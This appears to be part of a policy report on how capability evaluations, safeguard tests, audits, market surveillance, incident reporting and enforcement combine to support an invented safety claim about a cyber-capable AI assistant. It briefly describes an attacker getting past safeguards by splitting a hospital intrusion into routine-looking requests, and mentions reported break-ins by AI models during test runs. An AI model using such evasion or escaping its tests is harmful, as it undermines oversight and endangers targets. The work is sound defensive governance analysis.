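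Authorities could also penalise reported mistakes less severely. If the developer in the example paid $100,000 after reporting promptly, reporting would cost half as much as staying silent. The discount would need limits, or a company could repeatedly ignore its framework and confess each time. Raising all the fines would not have the same effect. With New York's original ceilings, a developer might have paid $10 million for a violation it reported. Hiding it would have risked another $30 million, but with a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost would have been only $4 million.

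## One safety claim checked with every instrument

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer claims that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than $10 million a year to the expected damage from serious cyberattacks by amateurs. The developer and the figure are invented, but the claim has the same form as the one in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case. No single instrument can test the claim, because it depends on facts about the model, the product and the company, and on what happens after release.

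### Five sub-claims

The argument for the claim needs all five of these sub-claims to be true:

- *The capability is correctly bounded.* Amateurs cannot get more dangerous help from the unprotected model than the developer's evaluators did.
- *The safeguards hold.* Getting past them takes so much effort that few attackers persist.
- *The deployed system matches the tested one.* Customers use the same model, filters and tools that the testers used.
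- *The company's records are accurate.* The tests took place as described, and the developer left out no bad results.
- *Failures are noticed and corrected.* When a safeguard stops working, the developer finds out and fixes it before the added risk passes $10 million a year.

The five also have to be sufficient, so Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim that their assistant cannot raise the risk by any route except the one they studied. A developer that tested only network break-ins might overlook how much its assistant helps people write ransomware. Their outline contains no claim that the developer's records are accurate. The omission is natural in a document the developer writes, but an outsider has to ask whether the records are accurate.

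The bound on capability is the hardest to establish. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

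They allow a partial exception when the worry is human misuse. Evaluators then only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, rather than find everything it could ever do. That is plausible when the attackers are amateurs but much less so when they work for a government, which is why the developer's claim specifies amateurs. The evaluators also lose much of their advantage if someone steals and publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then modify the model as freely as the evaluators can.

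The tested system can differ from the deployed one, but Clymer and colleagues ask for a "conservative proxy", meaning that any difference should make the safeguards look weaker in the test than they are in use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures, which identify a model by patterns in its behaviour, to confirm that customers get the audited model. A signature of the model alone would not reveal that the developer had switched off a filter, so someone would have to check the rest of the system separately.

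### What each instrument contributes

The table applies the five comparison properties to the invented claim. Its authorities are ones that a developer selling in the EU or the United States might face.

| Instrument | Sub-claim it tests | Object examined | Question answered | Evidence produced | Who acts, with what authority | When | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The capability is bounded | The model without safeguards | What can it do at its best? | Success rates on attack tasks | The developer, or testers it invites | Before release and after major changes | That better elicitation would reveal nothing more |
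| Safeguard evaluation | The safeguards hold | The model with its protections | How much effort does an attack take? | Hours or money needed to get past the safeguards | The developer, or testers it invites | Before release, then repeatedly | How many attackers will make that effort |
| Standard | None directly, but it supplies methods and limits for the others | A product, a test or an organisation | What is good enough? | None about this assistant | A standards body or the developer, usually without legal force | Ideally before testing | That anyone has met it |
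| Third-party audit | The records are accurate | The company, its records and its systems | Are the developer's statements true? | A report with a stated level of assurance | An independent auditor, under a contract or a legal duty | Periodically and after major changes | At the levels available today, that the developer did not deceive the auditor |
| Market surveillance | The deployed system matches the tested one | The product customers use | Does it comply with the law? | Documents, tests and inspections | A public authority, under the law | After release | How versions it did not examine behave |
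| Incident reporting | Failures are noticed | Harmful or dangerous events | What went wrong? | The company's account of an event | The developer, under a legal duty | Within days of discovery | How often failures happen |
| Enforcement | Failures are corrected | The company's conduct | Did it break the law, and what must it do? | Orders, penalties and rulings | A regulator or court, under the law | After a suspected breach | That a product nobody has acted against is safe |

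Most instruments also provide some evidence about a neighbouring sub-claim. An auditor who reruns a safeguard test learns about the safeguards as well as the records, and an authority that demands documents may catch a false one. But no instrument in the table measures how many amateurs will attempt an attack or how much damage each successful attack would do. The developer needs both numbers to compare the risk with its $10 million limit, and must get them from experts on the threat.

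### How the doubts add up

Suppose a reviewer examines all the evidence and is 95% confident in each sub-claim. If the five are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Five strong findings therefore still leave a 23% chance that at least one part of the argument is false.

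The sub-claims may not be independent, but the reviewer can still set limits on the chance that all five hold. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which presents a method for building safety cases, notes that the doubt about a conclusion is no greater than the sum of the doubts about its parts. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so the chance is at least 75%, and it is that low only if no two sub-claims can be false together. It can't exceed 95%, because that is the chance that each one holds on its own, and it reaches 95% if all five always fail together.

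The answer might fall in between because one event, such as a theft of the weights, could defeat several sub-claims at once. If a thief published the weights, amateurs could run the model without safeguards, modify it to draw out more of its abilities, and escape the developer's monitoring. Every sub-claim except the one about records would then fail. Suppose such a theft has a 3% chance of happening and accounts for three of the five percentage points of doubt about each of the four sub-claims it would defeat. If the remaining doubts are independent, the chance that all five sub-claims hold is about 85%.

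These percentages express the reviewer's confidence, not the probability of a disaster. The 77% is confidence in the argument for the claim, and the $10 million limit is part of the claim itself. If one sub-claim is false, the claim may still be true by luck, for example because the safeguards are weak but hardly anyone tries to get past them. The argument therefore supports 77% confidence in the claim, and the reviewer would need other evidence to go higher.

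*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined an argument from a safety case on cyber misuse that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, counting both evidence and reasoning steps, and a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole argument.

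They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence about uncertain future events. When they used less generous figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence, and allowed for some doubt about the reasoning steps, multiplying gave an overall confidence of 20%. The other method adds up the doubts, which came to more than 100%, so it guaranteed nothing. Their example shows why the sub-claim about noticing failures is so uncertain. A developer may rely on monitoring because it cannot predict new attacks, but then it cannot be sure its monitoring would recognise one.

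The inputs to such calculations are judgements, and two careful reviewers might choose 95% and 85% for the same sub-claim. If all five sub-claims are given 85%, the product falls to 44%. The total is therefore less reliable than the comparison between sub-claims. A reviewer who gives four sub-claims 95% and the accuracy of the records 60% knows to examine the records next, whatever the total. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that trying to estimate confidence could improve a safety case even though the numbers were hard to justify.

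### Why similar evaluations add less

The reviewer might ask for a second evaluation to raise confidence in one sub-claim. This helps less if both evaluations could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has a dangerous ability the developer missed. An evaluation has a 20% chance of missing the ability if it exists, and it never produces a false positive. If the evaluation finds nothing, the reviewer's estimate falls to about 8%. Suppose a second evaluation has the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first one's, both would miss an existing ability only 4% of the time, and two clean results would lower the estimate to under 2%.

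Suppose both evaluators use the same task list, and there is a 10% chance that it omits the tasks that would reveal the ability. Each evaluator still has a 20% chance of missing the ability, but the chance that both miss it rises from 4% to about 11%. After two clean results, the suspicion is about 4.5%. If the two evaluations shared every source of error, the second would leave the suspicion at 8%.

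Shared access causes a similar problem. If the developer gives both evaluators the same wrong version of the model, both may test it flawlessly and reach the same wrong conclusion. Shared funding affects the evaluators' incentives. Two firms that depend on the developer for future contracts may both stop searching once they have a result the developer will like, even if neither acts dishonestly.

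*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats two opinions as independent only if the evidence behind them does not overlap, and it uses different rules to combine independent and dependent evidence. In the method it adopts, uncertainty is usually 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of results. Eight results, all supporting the claim, therefore leave an uncertainty of 2/10, or 20%. Eight more from an independent source reduce it to 2/18, or about 11%. If the second source only re-examined the same eight results, an assessor should average the two opinions, and the uncertainty stays at 20%.

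Dependence therefore has opposite effects in the two calculations. When several different sub-claims must all be true, a shared cause of failure makes it more likely that they all hold, because the failures tend to occur together. When several tests support the same sub-claim, a shared weakness makes their agreement less informative. A reviewer who multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent may be too pessimistic about the whole argument and too optimistic about a sub-claim that rests on two similar tests.

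Repeating a test with the same tasks can still catch scoring mistakes and unlucky runs. But a developer that can fund only one more evaluation would usually learn more from a team that uses its own tasks, chooses which model version to test and has a different source of income.

### How one finding leads to another

The instruments depend on each other's results. Evaluators use a standard or safety framework to determine which abilities matter. The capability evaluation shows what the safeguards have to prevent, and the safeguard evaluation produces records that an auditor can check. The audit identifies the version and settings that a public authority should expect to find in use.

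Information also has to flow the other way. Suppose that, four months after release, an amateur uses the assistant to break into a hospital's booking system. The logs show that he split the attack into small requests that looked like routine maintenance, and that a filter designed to spot such patterns was off for his type of account.

After the developer reports the incident, the red team adds split requests to its tests, because its estimate of the effort needed for an attack may be far too high. If the assistant completed a step it had failed in the capability evaluation, the evaluators have to find out what the attacker did differently. The market surveillance authority can ask which other accounts lack the filter. The auditor looks for whoever approved the exception and asks why the release records don't mention it. If managers had known about the missing filter for months, a regulator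 would have evidence of negligence.

One incident can therefore reopen every sub-claim. If it reduces the reviewer's confidence in the safeguards from 95% to 50% and leaves confidence in the other four sub-claims unchanged, the chance that all five hold falls from 77% to 41%, assuming independence. That chance cannot exceed 50%, however good the other evidence is, until someone tests the safeguards again.

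Findings can also pass between companies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that OpenAI's incident apparently prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs, where it found the first of its break-ins. The disclosures then led to questions from the European Commission.

OpenAI had published the warning, so Anthropic did not have to wait for a regulator to pass it on. A confidential report might never have reached Anthropic. A hand-off can also fail inside a company, as it did before the Hugging Face breach, when staff traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. An incident report is more likely to lead to a useful test if it names the model version, settings and dates, and if a particular person has to decide which earlier conclusions to reopen.

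### Evidence that people mistake for something else

Readers can mistake each instrument's result for an answer to a question the instrument doesn't cover. Five such mistakes are especially likely with a claim like the developer's.

Readers may mistake a capability score for a measure of risk. If the assistant completes 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks, Barnett and Thiergart would expect a similar score on other tasks from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. The score also leaves out the safeguards and the attackers. In the earlier uplift calculation, the same model stayed within the risk limit when 15% of attackers persisted and exceeded it when 50% did. Conversely, Samadi points out that if a company publishes only results obtained with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it.

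A management certificate does not show that a frontier AI product is safe. People can easily assume it does because the inference is sometimes reasonable in other industries. Barrett and colleagues explain that standards for car electronics and aircraft software can specify how much safety work is needed for a given level of risk, so following the standard supports a claim about the product. They knew of no such standard for frontier AI in early 2025. EN 18286, adopted since then, does not fill the gap because it covers the provider's quality management.

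An outside test checks less than an audit does, though it is often called one. If an independent laboratory attacks the assistant for three weeks and fails to get past its safeguards, that is useful evidence that they hold. But the laboratory has not checked whether the developer hid an earlier failure or later changed the product. Brundage and colleagues found in late 2025 that most outside evaluators had only ordinary users' access, which is not enough to check either. People can also expect too much from a genuine audit. The public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less, and auditors call this difference the "expectations gap".

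The absence of incident reports may mean that nobody noticed or reported the incidents. If the invented developer has received no reports of misuse, a reviewer should ask what share of conversations it monitors and how many planted attacks its monitoring catches. The lack of reports is no evidence of safety if the company doesn't look for misuse, but a company that detects 90% of planted attacks and finds no real ones has some evidence, at least for attacks like those it planted.

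Finally, people may confuse a legal power with its use. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, but by early December its only known formal steps towards OpenAI and Anthropic were requests for information. An unused power may still deter a company, but the Commission's power to test the developer's assistant is not evidence that the assistant would pass.

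### Whether the boundaries between instruments are artificial

A practitioner might object that the instruments are never this separate in practice. In the deep audits Brundage and colleagues describe, the same team would attack the safeguards, read the release records and interview staff. The AI Office is also moving towards mixed methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Uuk reports that at a November meeting, the AI Office presented a single overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

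Combining the work has advantages. An engineer might mention in an interview that one customer's filter behaves oddly, and a tester on the same team could check it that afternoon. If separate organisations ran the interviews and tests, the remark might never reach anyone able to follow it up. Rigid boundaries could also let each assessor assume that a difficult question was somebody else's job.

This is a good argument for putting people with different skills on one team, but the evidence they collect still supports different conclusions. Suppose the team spends 200 hours attacking the safeguards without success, finds the release records in order and hears from ten employees that managers take safety seriously. The failed attacks are some evidence of how hard the safeguards are to break, but attacking for longer would not reveal whether the developer hid a failed test. The records and interviews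 might reveal that, but however many the team collected, it could not tell from them how long the next attacker will need.

A single team can preserve these distinctions in a combined report by stating, for each conclusion, which sub-claim it supports, which version of the assistant the team examined, what evidence it used and which facts it took on trust. A reader could then see, for example, that the team had confirmed the safeguards by testing them but had taken the developer's word that customers were using the same version.
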